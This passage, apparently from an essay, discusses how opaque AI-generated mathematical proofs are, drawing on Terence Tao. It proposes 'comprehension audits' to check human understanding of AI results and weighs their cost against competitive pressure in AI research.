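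When people don't understand how an AI system works, its results can also be harder to understand, and vice versa. Tao notes that AI tools reveal little about how they reach a solution, especially when a company keeps their workings secret. A human author can describe the false starts and when an approach began to work. If researchers could recover the same history from a model's internal activity, they might understand its proofs faster.

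One proposal for AI-written research is a "comprehension audit", which checks whether people understand a result as well as whether it is correct. Tao's expert-level talk would be a simple version. A stricter audit would have to fail people who can only repeat an AI's summary fluently. Auditors could remove an assumption and ask which step fails, or change a sign in the argument and see whether the authors notice. The people who wrote the shorter guides to the Riemann proof could pass such an audit on parts of the argument but not on the whole.

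Audits would take time from experts, who are already the scarcest resource in Tao's five stages. The delay does little harm in mathematics, because a theorem stays true while people study it. It does more harm in AI research, where a company that stops to understand its model's latest improvement may fall behind one that only checks that the improvement works. But a misunderstanding would also do more damage in AI research, because whatever people had missed would carry over to the next model.
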